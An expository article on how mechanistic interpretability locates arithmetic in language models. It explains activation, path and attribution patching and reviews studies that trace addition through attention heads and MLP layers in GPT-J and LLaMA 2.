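# Locating arithmetic in the attention heads and MLP layers of large language models

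## How a transformer handles a sum, and how its parts are tested

Large language models can complete "42 + 34 =" with the right number in a single step, without writing out any working. They learn to do this, without a built-in calculator, from the same training on text that lets them translate and recall facts, so some parts of the network must produce the 76. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations, have been looking for those parts since 2023, when *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan) mapped them layer by layer. Later studies examined smaller units, including a few attention heads in Meta's LLaMA 2 that read the numbers and the operation.

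This work roughly suggests that some parts carry the numbers to the end of the prompt and other parts, in later layers, turn them into an answer. Saying that a part has been located is a fairly modest claim, because *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) defines localisation as finding which parts of a network matter for a chosen behaviour, leaving aside what those parts compute.

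### From tokens to logits

Take the prompt "3 + 5 =". A tokeniser cuts the text into units called tokens, here "3", "+", "5" and "=", and the model looks up a long vector of numbers for each. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position, which every later part of the network reads from and adds to. The models in this literature are decoder-only transformers: stacks of layers that predict the next token from the tokens before it. Each layer holds a set of attention heads and one MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward module). Stolfo and colleagues write the update at position $t$ in layer $l$ as

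$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + a_t^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)}$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, $a$ is what the attention heads add and $m$ is what the MLP layer adds. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2 has 32 layers of 32 heads, so 1,024 heads in all. "Head 13.11" means head 11 of layer 13.

An attention head can use information from earlier positions, whereas the MLP layer transforms the vector at each position separately. The head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position up to and including it, and converts the match scores into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average the value vectors from those positions, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the stream at the current position. A head at "=" that puts nearly all its weight on "5" therefore copies part of the vector at "5" into the stream at "=". A mask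 rules out later positions, so nothing at "3" can depend on the "5".

Only attention heads can bring the operands (the numbers in the calculation) to the last position, where the model predicts the answer, because the MLP layers, the normalisation steps and the final readout all work on one position at a time. The last position starts with the same vector for "=" in every sum, so whatever distinguishes "3 + 5 =" from "3 + 6 =" must arrive through a head. This follows from the architecture without any experiment, but the architecture doesn't determine the form in which the information arrives. The position of "5" can receive the "3" and the "+", so a model could in principle compute the 8 there, and a later head could carry it to the last position.

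Inside an MLP layer, a first matrix and a nonlinear function turn the incoming vector into a list of activations, one for each hidden unit, or neuron. A second matrix turns the activations back into a vector that fits the residual stream. Each neuron owns one row of that second matrix, so the output is a plain sum, which Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, write (leaving out bias terms) as

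$$h_{out} = \sum_n h_{post}^{n}\, v_{out}^{n}$$

Here $h_{post}^{n}$ is the activation of neuron $n$, a single number that varies with the prompt, and $v_{out}^{n}$ is its fixed row vector. The neuron can only add a multiple of this vector to the stream. This makes single neurons convenient to study, because researchers can examine separately which sums raise the activation and which answers the vector promotes. Only the output side is this simple, since the activation may depend on the incoming vector in a complicated way.

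After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream at "=" into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If "8" has the highest logit, the model's top prediction is correct. Because heads and MLP layers all add their outputs to the same stream, their direct contributions to a logit also add up, apart from the effect of a normalisation step at the end.

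### What the tokeniser does to the task

All this assumed that each number is one token, which depends on the model. Nikankin and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B has a single token for each integer from 0 to 1,000. Their prompts always have four tokens, and the next token is the whole answer. GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, has a vocabulary made by byte pair encoding, which merges character sequences that occur often in text. Singh and Strouse (2024) point out in *Tokenization counts* that this method can give 710 its own token but split 711 into several. Stolfo and colleagues kept their GPT-J operands and results between 1 and 300 because the tokeniser splits larger integers.

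LLaMA 2 gives every digit its own token, so it needs two predictions to produce the answer 76. An experiment that scores a single token must either use only one-digit answers or supply part of the answer in advance. For example, the prompt can be "42 plus 34 is equal to 7", which leaves only the 6 to predict. The 6 depends only on the operands' final digits, 2 and 4, while the 7 depends on the tens digits and on whether the final digits produce a carry. Llama 3 has a single token for 76, so it must predict both digits at once. Two studies that both report "the parts that do addition" may therefore have tested rather different skills.

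Behavioural evidence suggests that the way a tokeniser splits numbers has a large effect on accuracy. Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers. Its tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. Adding commas forces the grouping 8, 302 and 080, which lines up the place values of the operands and the answer. Commas raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%, and other separators worked about as well. Without them, accuracy was 8.25% on problems where the answer had more digits than either operand, and nearly every wrong answer had its first three digits right and its fourth wrong. Such regular errors suggest that tokenisation affects how the model does the addition. The tests used models from March 2023, and the gap was smaller in GPT-4.

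### Activation patching, with a worked example

A head at "=" may attend to "5" without affecting the answer, so researchers test whether the answer depends on the head by intervening on it. In activation patching, they replace one component's activation with the value it had on another prompt, called the counterfactual prompt, and measure how the output changes. The counterfactual prompt is usually a minimally changed version of the original. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs: a clean run that stores the activations, a corrupted run on the counterfactual prompt, and a patched run that repeats the corrupted run with one component set to its clean value.

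Suppose a head carries the second operand to the last position. The clean prompt is "3 + 5 =" and the counterfactual is "3 + 1 =", whose answer is 4. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Run | Logit of "8" | Logit of "4" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, "3 + 5 =" | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Corrupted, "3 + 1 =" | 9 | 13 | −4 |
| Corrupted, with the head's clean output | 12 | 10 | 2 |

Patching this one head raised the logit difference from −4 to 2, where full recovery would have raised it to 4. The normalised effect is (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.75, so the head closes three quarters of the gap.

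If the same head is tested with "2 + 5 =" as the counterfactual, the second operand is 5 in both runs, so the head's output is the same in both and the patch does nothing. The head scores zero even though it is as important as before, because the two prompts don't differ in the information it carries. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching traces the difference between two prompts and therefore does not detect components unaffected by that difference. The next table shows the expected results for an idealised head that carries only the second operand and an idealised MLP layer that writes only the result.

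| Counterfactual to "3 + 5 =" | What changes | Operand head | Result-writing MLP layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 + 1 =" | second operand, result | effect | effect |
| "2 + 5 =" | first operand, result | none | effect |
| "3 × 5 =" | operator, result | none | effect |
| "6 + 2 =" | both operands | effect | none |

The last row is the clever one. Stolfo and colleagues paired questions such as the sum of 25 and 7 with the sum of 14 and 18, which share the answer 32. A component that matters when the result changes, but hardly at all when only the operands do, probably has to do with the result. (With one shared answer there is no second logit to subtract, so one looks at how far the shared answer falls.)

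In another contrast, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) compared "42 plus 34 is equal to" with "42 nothing 34 is equal to" in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*. This keeps both operands but removes the calculation, so the test would miss a head that copies the 34 regardless of the word before it. The test identifies components that respond to the presence of a calculation, a narrower, or at least different, class from components that carry numbers.

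Some studies corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of the key tokens instead of swapping the tokens. Zhang and Nanda advise against this where a swap is possible, since noise puts the network into states that did not occur in training. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, they found that swapping operands concentrated the measured effect in particular MLP layers up to four times more sharply than adding noise did. They also prefer the logit difference to probability as a measure. Probability responds unevenly to changes in a logit. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

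### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

The worked example put clean activations into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. This tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run and tests whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Addition shows why the two tests are not symmetric.

Let the counterfactual be "2 + 7 =", with both operands changed, and let one head carry each operand. Denoise the second-operand head and the last position receives a 2 and a 5, which points to 7. The correct 8 does not come back. Noise the same head and the last position receives a 3 and a 7, which points to 10, so the 8 is lost. The head is necessary and, on its own, insufficient. (The logit difference between 8 and 9 might rise under denoising anyway, because the 9 has lost its support. Heimersheim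 and Nanda recommend checking the separate logits for this reason.)

If two heads each carry the 5, noising one leaves the other in place, so neither looks necessary. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found this kind of redundancy in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. They tested it on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". When they disabled all the heads that normally copy the name to the output, the score fell by only 5% because backup heads took over the copying.

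Disabling a component in this way is called knockout, or ablation, and needs no matched prompt. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the component's average output as a constant, and zero is an arbitrary replacement for it. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts, which removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant. The choice of prompts therefore matters here too. Averaging over addition prompts alone removes the particular operands but may preserve the fact that the operation is addition, while averaging over all four operations also obscures the operation.

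### Patching routes, and approximating patches

Patching a component normally affects everything downstream of it. Path patching restricts the change to chosen routes and holds other components at their original values. Wang and colleagues introduced it to separate a head's direct effect on the output from effects that pass through other heads. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended it to any set of paths. Take a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds to the stream. Written out in full, its output is

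$$f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path through the network. Path patching feeds the counterfactual input into some of these copies and the original input into the rest. If the output barely changes, the patched paths were unimportant on that dataset. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues stress that a localisation claim may not hold for other inputs.

In arithmetic, the measured effect of a head depends heavily on which components stay fixed. In the version by Wang and colleagues, a head's direct effect includes its effect through later MLP layers, because the method recomputes those layers. If an experimenter froze the MLP layers too, a head that delivers the "5" would show little effect on the logit of "8", since nothing could add the 5 to the 3.

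The trouble with all these tests is cost. One prompt pair requires a separate run for every component, and an MLP layer in Llama 3 8B has more than 13,000 neurons. Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate from the gradient, the rate at which the output score $M$ changes with the activation $a$. For a patch that changes the activation by $\delta$, it approximates

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

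According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass in total to score all the components. A variant, edge attribution patching, scores the connections between components.

The estimate assumes the network is linear around the starting point, so it can be badly wrong where the network curves. For example, let $M = a^2$ and patch $a$ from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8, but the gradient at the start is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error in real models to nonlinearity downstream of the patched component, and only a little to the component's own nonlinearity. They add the next term of the Taylor expansion, $\frac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. In the example, this term adds the missing 4. On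 Llama 3.1 8B, a version that applies the correction in five small steps cut the error by up to 82%. Rankings of heads or neurons from attribution patching alone are best used as a shortlist for full patching.

### Faithfulness

Tests of single components yield a list. A circuit is a set of components, or of connections between them, that someone claims is enough for the behaviour, and the usual check is to disable everything outside it and see how much performance survives. That share is the circuit's faithfulness:

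$$F(C) = \frac{s(C) - s(\emptyset)}{s(M) - s(\emptyset)}$$

Here $s(M)$ is the score of the full model on clean prompts, $s(C)$ the score with only the circuit $C$ intact, and $s(\emptyset)$ the corrupted score, with every component disabled. A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the model with every component disabled.

Faithfulness depends on the score used to calculate it. As a proxy for accuracy, Nikankin and colleagues divide the logit of the correct answer by the highest logit of any token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the circuit gives the correct answer a logit of 19 and a wrong answer the highest logit, 20, and that the corrupted score is 0.5. The circuit's score is 19 / 20 = 0.95 and its faithfulness is (0.95 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.9, although it gets the sum wrong. Raw logits also have an arbitrary zero, as Heimersheim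 and Nanda note. Adding the same constant to all of them would change the circuit's score but not its predictions.

A circuit can score high on faithfulness and still be missing parts that the model uses. Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads kept 87% of the full model's logit difference (they subtracted no corrupted score). They also tested completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. The two did behave alike when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of 3.09 between them, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. High faithfulness therefore shows only that a set of parts is nearly enough under the chosen knockout. Researchers also dispute whether a behaviour has a single circuit at all.

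## The first map: which layers matter at which position (Stolfo and colleagues, 2023)

At EMNLP in December 2023, Stolfo and colleagues presented what was, to their knowledge, the first attempt to apply mechanistic interpretability to mathematical reasoning in transformer language models. Testing every neuron of a model with billions of parameters would have taken too long, so they worked with whole layers. Each intervention replaced the entire output that one layer's attention, or one MLP layer, adds to the residual stream at one position.

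### Models, prompts and swaps

The main results are for GPT-J. The team repeated the two-operand experiment on Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic. They used six wordings for each of the four operators, from "11 + 7 =" to "How much is 11 plus 7?", and put two solved examples of the same operation before each question. For each combination of wording and operator, they drew 50 pairs of questions, which makes 1,200 pairs for GPT-J. Both questions in a pair had the same wording and operator but separately drawn operands.

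The tokenisers set an upper limit of 300 for GPT-J and restricted LLaMA and Goat to single-digit answers. Another run gave GPT-J numbers written as words, from "one" to "twenty". On questions written with numerals, GPT-J was right 67.8% of the time overall, 82.8% on multiplication and 40.8% on division, so this is partly a map of a model that gets arithmetic wrong.

To trace the operator, Stolfo and colleagues kept the operands and changed the operation, pairing the sum of 11 and 7 with their product.

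### The indirect effect

For each pair, they ran one question with a single component $z$ patched from the other. Let $r$ be the answer to the question being run and $r'$ the answer to the question that supplied the activation (the paper has the symbols the other way round). With $P$ for the probability before the patch and $P^*$ for the probability after it, the indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{IE}(z) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} - 1\right) + \left(\frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)} - 1\right)\right]$$

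The first term is the relative gain of the alternative answer, and the second measures the loss of the original one. Suppose the model is running "11 + 7 =", so $r$ is 18, and the activation comes from "20 + 5 =", so $r'$ is 25. Before the patch, 18 has a probability of 0.60 and 25 has 0.02. Afterwards they have 0.40 and 0.10. (These numbers are invented.) Then

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\frac{0.10}{0.02} - 1\right) + \left(\frac{0.60}{0.40} - 1\right)\right] = \frac{1}{2}[4 + 0.5] = 2.25$$

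Most of this score comes from 25, although 18 is still four times as likely. Measuring relative changes gives large effects a lot of weight. Adding 2 to the logit of an unlikely answer multiplies its probability by about 7, and adding 4 multiplies it by about 55. Heimersheim and Nanda list the difference in log probabilities among the measures without this kind of distortion. Stolfo and colleagues repeated the GPT-J measurements with log probabilities and reached the same conclusions, so the choice of formula probably doesn't determine which sites stand out.

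### Three stages

Replacing activations in GPT-J had large effects in three places. The earliest was the first MLP layer at the operand tokens, which is unsurprising because the two questions differ only in their operands, and replacing that layer's output at "7" has much the same effect as replacing the 7 itself. The next was attention at the last position in layers 11 to 18, with the largest effect at layer 13. The last was the MLP layers around layer 20, also at the last position, with a peak at layers 19 and 20 for all four operators. Changing the operator instead of the operands produced a similar pattern that started at the operator tokens.

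This alone doesn't show whether the attention layers carry the operands or an answer computed at an earlier position. Pairs of different sums with the same answer help distinguish the two, because if the layers carried the answer, a patch would replace it with an identical one and should change very little. With these pairs, the attention layers kept much the same profile across layers, again peaking at layer 13. They therefore seem to carry information about the operands, though they could carry partial results as well.

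By contrast, the effect of the late MLP layers fell sharply when the answer was held fixed, and the largest remaining effects were at layers 14 to 18. Patches at layers 19 and 20 were also the most likely to correct a wrong prediction, while patches at layers 14 to 17 more often made a correct one wrong. These results are consistent with the earlier of these layers still working with the operands and layers 19 and 20 adding information about the result.

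To compare models, Stolfo and colleagues computed the share of the total MLP effect that falls on the later half of the layers at the last position:

$$\mathrm{RI} = \frac{\sum_{m \in \text{late}} \log(\mathrm{IE}(m) + 1)}{\sum_{m \in \text{all}} \log(\mathrm{IE}(m) + 1)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over every MLP layer at every position.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Late share, answers differ | Late share, same answer |
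|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 67.8% | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, number words | 81.3% | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 59.9% | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA 7B | 97.2% | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat | 85.6% | 33.5% | 7.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B, three operands | 0.9% | 13.5% | 6.7% |
| The same after fine-tuning | 39.7% | 24.7% | 13.6% |

The share drops in every row, but some of the drop may come from the formula. If both questions have the same answer, write $x$ for $P^*(r)/P(r)$, and the indirect effect reduces to

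$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{(x-1)^2}{2x}$$

A patch that doubles the probability of the answer scores 0.25, while one that raises it by a tenth scores about 0.0045. A change ten times as large gets a score 55 times as high, so components with modest effects add very little to the total. The formula can't be the whole explanation, because it shrinks small effects without changing their order, and here the peak moved to other layers. The move of the peak is therefore better evidence than the size of the drop.

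### Retrieving a number and recalling a fact

Two further tasks on GPT-J test whether the late MLP layers matter whenever the answer is a number, or for any question at all. In the first, the answer is already in the prompt, as in "Paul has 3 apples and 8 pens. How many pens does Paul have?" The paired prompt is identical except that it asks about the apples. GPT-J got 86.7% of these right. The strongest MLP effect was at the word for the thing asked about, with a weaker effect at the last position in layers 14 to 20. The late layers' share of the effect was 8.7%, compared with 40.2% for arithmetic.

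The second task was factual recall, with templates from the LAMA benchmark such as "Paris is the capital of". The paired prompts had different subjects. The early MLP layers at the subject had the largest effect, and the late MLP layers accounted for only 4.2% of the total.

These shares need careful interpretation because the late layers' share can fall when another site's effect grows, even if their own effect stays the same. The choice of measure also matters. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that probability gave more weight to the last token of the subject than the logit difference did. This could account for some of the contrast between factual recall and arithmetic, although the indirect effect uses relative changes in probability, a somewhat different measure.

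Layer 19 had the largest effect among the late MLP layers on every task, so it isn't specific to arithmetic. Stolfo and colleagues therefore examined it more closely by patching each of the 4,096 dimensions of its output separately. (They call these dimensions neurons, but they are coordinates of the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream, not hidden units.) For each task, they took the 400 dimensions with the largest effects and counted how many the tasks shared.

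| Tasks compared | Overlap in the top 400 |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic in numerals and in number words | 50% |
| Arithmetic and number retrieval | 22–23% |
| Arithmetic and factual recall | 9–10% |
| Two random rankings (expected) | 9.8% |

Numerals and number words share few tokens, so an overlap of 50% is decent evidence that part of layer 19's contribution depends on the calculation rather than on how the numbers are written. The overlap with retrieval is more than twice the chance level, which suggests that some dimensions are used for numerical answers in general. The overlap is not weighted by the size of the effects, so two tasks could share their few most important dimensions and still have a low overlap.

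The results separate arithmetic from copying and recall, but neither of those comparison tasks requires the model to combine two inputs into something new. The same late layers might be just as active when a model works out which of two dates is earlier, so "specific to arithmetic" is a bit stronger than the experiments support.

### Three operands and fine-tuning

GPT-J correctly answered fewer than 10% of questions such as "What is the difference between 20 and the ratio between 12 and 4?" Stolfo and colleagues switched to Pythia 2.8B because it takes less compute to train, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 sets of operands for each of 29 wordings. Its accuracy on new questions rose from 0.9% to 39.7%.

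Before training, the only MLP sites with a clear effect were the early layers at the operands and the very last layer at the last position. After training, the site in the middle-to-late layers at the last position appeared, and the late share rose from 13.5% to 24.7%. The site appeared along with the skill, although this is one model and one training run. The evidence that the site carries the result is weaker here, because the late share also doubled, from 6.7% to 13.6%, when the answer was held fixed. After training, the share was less than twice as large when the answer could change as when it was fixed, compared with more than seven times as large for two operands in the same model.

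Larger models have trouble with three operands too. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) tested GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters, on expressions such as "75 + 16 - 48 =". Its accuracy was at most 12% on each of four datasets. They used early decoding, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the network to see which token ranks highest at that point. In 62% of the questions, at most one operand ever became the top token after an attention layer. They suggest the model fails because too little of the input reaches the last position.

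But the same readout usually misses an operand on two-operand sums too. In 64% of those cases only one operand came up as the top token, and the model still got 79% of the larger sums right. An operand can evidently be in the residual stream in a form that early decoding doesn't pick up, so its absence from the readout is weak evidence that it never arrived.

*Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) used a similar readout to look for the intermediate result of a longer calculation in LLaMA 3.2-3B, a newer and smaller model. When the result appeared, it was in layers 16 to 27, and it became the top token only after the MLP layer had added its output. This is consistent with the roles the 2023 map gives to attention and MLP layers.

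### Later models, and what whole layers can't settle

Later studies also found the attention stage in newer models. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, swapped activations between two questions, layer by layer, in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Olmo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. In all four, swapping the output of particular attention layers at the last position greatly raised the probability of the other question's answer. In Llama 3 8B, the second operand reached that position at layer 15 and the first at layer 16. *All for One* (2025) points to the same two layers with a different test, which cuts the last position off from the earlier tokens one layer at a time.

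In the GPT-NeoX-20B study, Baeumel and colleagues changed a single operand or the operator and found the strongest attention effects in layers 12 to 19 of 44. They also compared the model with GPT-2 XL, which solved 8% of small additions and none of the larger ones. In GPT-2 XL, the readouts after attention and after the MLP layers looked much alike, and Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the division of labour between attention and MLP layers appears to be crucial for arithmetic. That conclusion seems too strong, because the two models differ in many ways besides their arithmetic.

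Stolfo and colleagues measured the effects of whole layers, so their results don't identify which attention heads carry the information, a limitation they acknowledge. The effect at layer 13 could come from one head or many. Different heads might carry the first operand and the operator, and two heads with opposite effects could partly cancel, making a layer look unimportant. Later experiments on LLaMA 2 traced much of the attention layers' contribution to a few heads.

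It is also unclear what the late MLP layers compute. A large effect at layer 19 that shrinks when the answer stays the same would fit a table of memorised sums, a method that works digit by digit, or a layer that merely strengthens an answer already partly formed in layers 14 to 18 equally well. As Baeumel and colleagues point out, this kind of patching finds modules that can produce the right output, but it isn't suited to tracing the steps in between. The 2023 study also didn't disable everything outside the three sites to test whether those sites were enough to produce the answer.

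## A few heads in LLaMA 2 that read operands and operators (Zhang and colleagues, 2024)

At ICML in 2024, Zhang and colleagues narrowed the search from whole layers to single attention heads. They patched all 1,024 heads of LLaMA 2 7B one at a time and found that fewer than 5% of them, at most 51, had much direct effect on the answer. Several of the strongest attend mainly to the operands or the operator. Knocking out the top ten removes most of the model's arithmetic ability. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned only the key heads.

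There is good evidence that these heads matter, but much weaker evidence that they are the only heads that matter or that each one carries the number or operation it attends to.

### Prompts with the calculation taken out

Zhang and colleagues made 10,000 addition prompts by filling 36 templates with random single-token names, objects and numbers. Some prompts are bare equations such as "3 + 5 =", while others are statements, questions, or short stories about how long a war lasted or how many apples Mary has. The models gave the correct next token an average probability of 82%, and the researchers kept only the prompts that the models answered correctly.

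Each prompt has a counterfactual version with the same grammar, in which irrelevant words or symbols replace those that indicate a calculation. For example, "3 + 5 =" becomes "3 < 5 =", and "plus" becomes "nothing". In the counterfactual apple story, Mary has 3 apples and gains 4 cups, and the question is how many tables John has. The model's top prediction changes from 7 to 1.

Some signs of arithmetic remain after the swap. After "3 < 5 =", the five most likely tokens are all digits, so the model still predicts a number. After "42 nothing 34 is equal to 7", the correct next digit, 6, is still the second most likely token. The model may still be adding to some extent without the "plus", in which case the comparison understates the effect of the heads that take part.

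### How a head gets its score

For each pair, Zhang and colleagues ran the original prompt and replaced one head's output at the last position with its output on the counterfactual. This is noising, so it tests whether the head is necessary. The score of head $n$ is the relative change in the logit of the correct answer, averaged over all pairs:

$$s_n = \frac{\text{logit}_{\text{patched}} - \text{logit}_{\text{original}}}{\text{logit}_{\text{original}}}$$

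All other heads keep their original outputs, so a change at an earlier position cannot reach the last position. Patching the last position is therefore enough here.

The paper gives two conflicting accounts of what the MLP layers do during path patching. Its pseudocode holds them fixed as well, but an appendix lets them recompute. The appendix describes the method as Wang and colleagues introduced it, and the team probably ran that version, since a head that delivers an operand would have very little measured effect if the MLP layers were fixed.

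A head is a "key head" if patching it lowers the answer's logit by more than 5%. (This threshold is unrelated to the claim that fewer than 5% of heads matter.) The effect of a given percentage drop on the answer's odds depends on the starting logit. If the other logits don't change, a 14% drop from a logit of 20 is a drop of 2.8, which cuts the odds of the answer against any rival by a factor of about 16. The same percentage drop from a logit of 10 is 1.4, which cuts the odds by a factor of 4.

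The raw logit also gives a good score to a head that raises the logits of all ten digits equally, which doesn't help the model choose between them. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) points out that a head may also help by lowering the logits of wrong answers. The raw logit of the right answer misses that contribution, which is a good reason to prefer the logit difference, as Zhang and Nanda recommend.

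### Where the key heads are

Patching head 12.22 lowered the right answer's logit by 14.0%, the largest effect the study reports. Zhang and colleagues place most of the key heads in layers 12 to 17 of 32. Patching a few other heads made the right answer more likely.

The MLP layers up to layer 16 had almost no effect at the last position, while those after layer 17 raised or lowered the logit by about 10%. Stolfo and colleagues found the same order in GPT-J, with attention first and the MLP layers after it. The patches cover only the last position, so the experiment did not test the early MLP layers at the operand tokens, which also had large effects in GPT-J.

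The strongest heads are only loosely concentrated in layers 12 to 17. Here are the ten strongest on the study's own prompts, next to the ten strongest on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems the team tested later.

| Found on | Top ten heads |
|---|---|
| Both | 11.8, 12.22, 13.11, 15.26, 16.0, 22.25 |
| The study's own prompts only | 14.27, 18.24, 18.26, 30.31 |
| GSM8K only | 14.31, 19.6, 21.17, 29.5 |

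Half of the top ten heads on the study's own prompts are outside layers 12 to 17. Only two MLP layers can use the output of head 30.31, so it seems unlikely to supply them with operands. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) suggests another role for such late heads. Of 20 important heads in GPT-J, 11 attend to the operands and feed later MLP layers. Five others, nearly all in layers 24 to 26 of 28, attend to the last token and pass the sum from earlier MLP layers to the logits.

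That study also supports the idea that a few heads account for most of the attention heads' effect, and it tested the heads together instead of one by one. Patching 17 of GPT-J's 448 heads had 80% of the effect of patching all of them, and patching 20 heads (4.5%) had 84%.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at the four operations separately. Addition and subtraction have almost the same key heads, though the sizes of their effects differ. Multiplication and division have more key heads, which the researchers attribute to the greater complexity of these operations. The scoring could also contribute, because if the answers to multiplication and division questions start from lower logits, the same absolute drop is a larger percentage and more heads will pass the 5% threshold.

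### Knocking the heads out

The team then disabled heads in order of their scores, replacing each head's output with its average over the counterfactual prompts. Disabling the top ten reduced accuracy by 69%, while disabling heads in random order changed it by no more than about 2%.

This knockout removes more information than the patch that produced the ranking. The patch compares two prompts with the same numbers, while the knockout uses an average over prompts with many different numbers, so it also removes information about which operands the prompt contains. Measuring accuracy also avoids one problem with the raw logit, because an equal change to the logits of all ten digits would not change accuracy.

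The result for random heads depends on how many are disabled and how. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, ran a similar control on the same model. Disabling 100 random heads broke 33% of two-digit additions and 20% of two-digit subtractions. A hundred is about a tenth of the model's heads, and on average would include about one of the top ten arithmetic heads. Lan and colleagues also set the outputs to zero, which can do much more damage than replacing them with their mean. In *The Readout Shortcut* (2026), a study of how small models produce an answer after written-out working, zeroing a single head of Gemma lowered accuracy by 19.4 percentage points, while replacing its output with the mean lowered it by 0.5. The two methods gave closer results for groups of heads. The two random-head controls don't contradict each other, but "random heads don't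 matter" holds only for the milder kind of knockout.

### What the heads attend to and what the MLP layers add

Zhang and colleagues averaged the key heads' attention weights at the last position over 1,000 prompts to see what each head read. Heads 13.11 and 12.22 attended mostly to the two numbers, while heads 14.2 and 11.8 attended mostly to the operator, whether it was a symbol such as "+" or a word such as "minus", "times" or "over". None of these heads attended much to the rest of the sentence.

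For the MLP layers, the team measured how closely a vector in the network points in the same direction as the unembedding vector of a number token, the vector that determines that token's logit. If $m^{(l)}$ is what the MLP layer adds to the residual stream in layer $l$, and $W_U[C]$ is the unembedding vector of the answer $C$, the measure is the cosine similarity

$$\frac{m^{(l)} \cdot W_U[C]}{\lVert m^{(l)} \rVert \, \lVert W_U[C] \rVert}$$

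They first used the same measure to compare the input of each MLP layer with the two operands. The similarity is near zero up to layer 12, rises sharply between layers 12 and 17, where many of the key heads are, and then gradually declines. From layer 17 onwards, at about the point where this similarity peaks, the output of the MLP layers points increasingly towards the right answer and away from other numbers.

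The results are similar for LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers of 40 heads each, and Mistral 7B. Both models have few key heads, mostly in the middle layers. For each model, an appendix lists the layer where the similarities start to change, the layer where the trend turns, and the layer where it ends.

| Model | Start | Turn | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 13 | 18 | 28 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 13 | 18 | 35 |
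| Mistral 7B | 13 | 20 | 28 |

The turning points for the operands and for the answer nearly coincide in all three models. These checks cover patching and similarity, while the knockout and transfer results come from the 7B model. Two of the three models also belong to the same family, so the evidence that the findings generalize is modest.

The curves are consistent with heads passing the operands to MLP layers, which then calculate with them, but they don't show how the MLP layers do this. The measure also misses anything the model stores in a direction unrelated to the token it eventually produces.

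### One worked sum

Zhang and colleagues offer an account of the calculation based on a single example, "4 + 3 =". They ranked the digits by how closely each MLP layer's contribution pointed towards them. The 3 ranked first at layer 17, the 4 at layer 19, a 6 at layer 20 and a 1 at layer 21. The answer, 7, ranked first at layers 22, 23, 25 and 27. Its neighbours 6 and 8 also ranked high at layer 23 but dropped back later. They conclude that the MLP layers calculate "layer-by-layer" and may get close to the answer before reaching it.

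An appendix compares this with how a computer adds 3 and 4, which are 011 and 100 in binary. The computer adds from the right, so its partial results are 1, 11 and 111, or 1, 3 and 7. The appendix gives the model's partial results as 4, 6 and 7, or 100, 110 and 111, as if the model filled in the same answer from the left.

I wouldn't rely on this example because it is only one sum, and an unusually easy one.

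In binary, 3 and 4 have no 1s in the same place, so adding them requires no carrying, and any method that merges the two patterns gets 7. A sum such as 3 + 3 would be a better test, because every 1 in it produces a carry. With only ten digits to rank at each layer, a plausible-looking sequence can also appear by chance. The 1 at layer 21 also doesn't fit the series 4, 6, 7.

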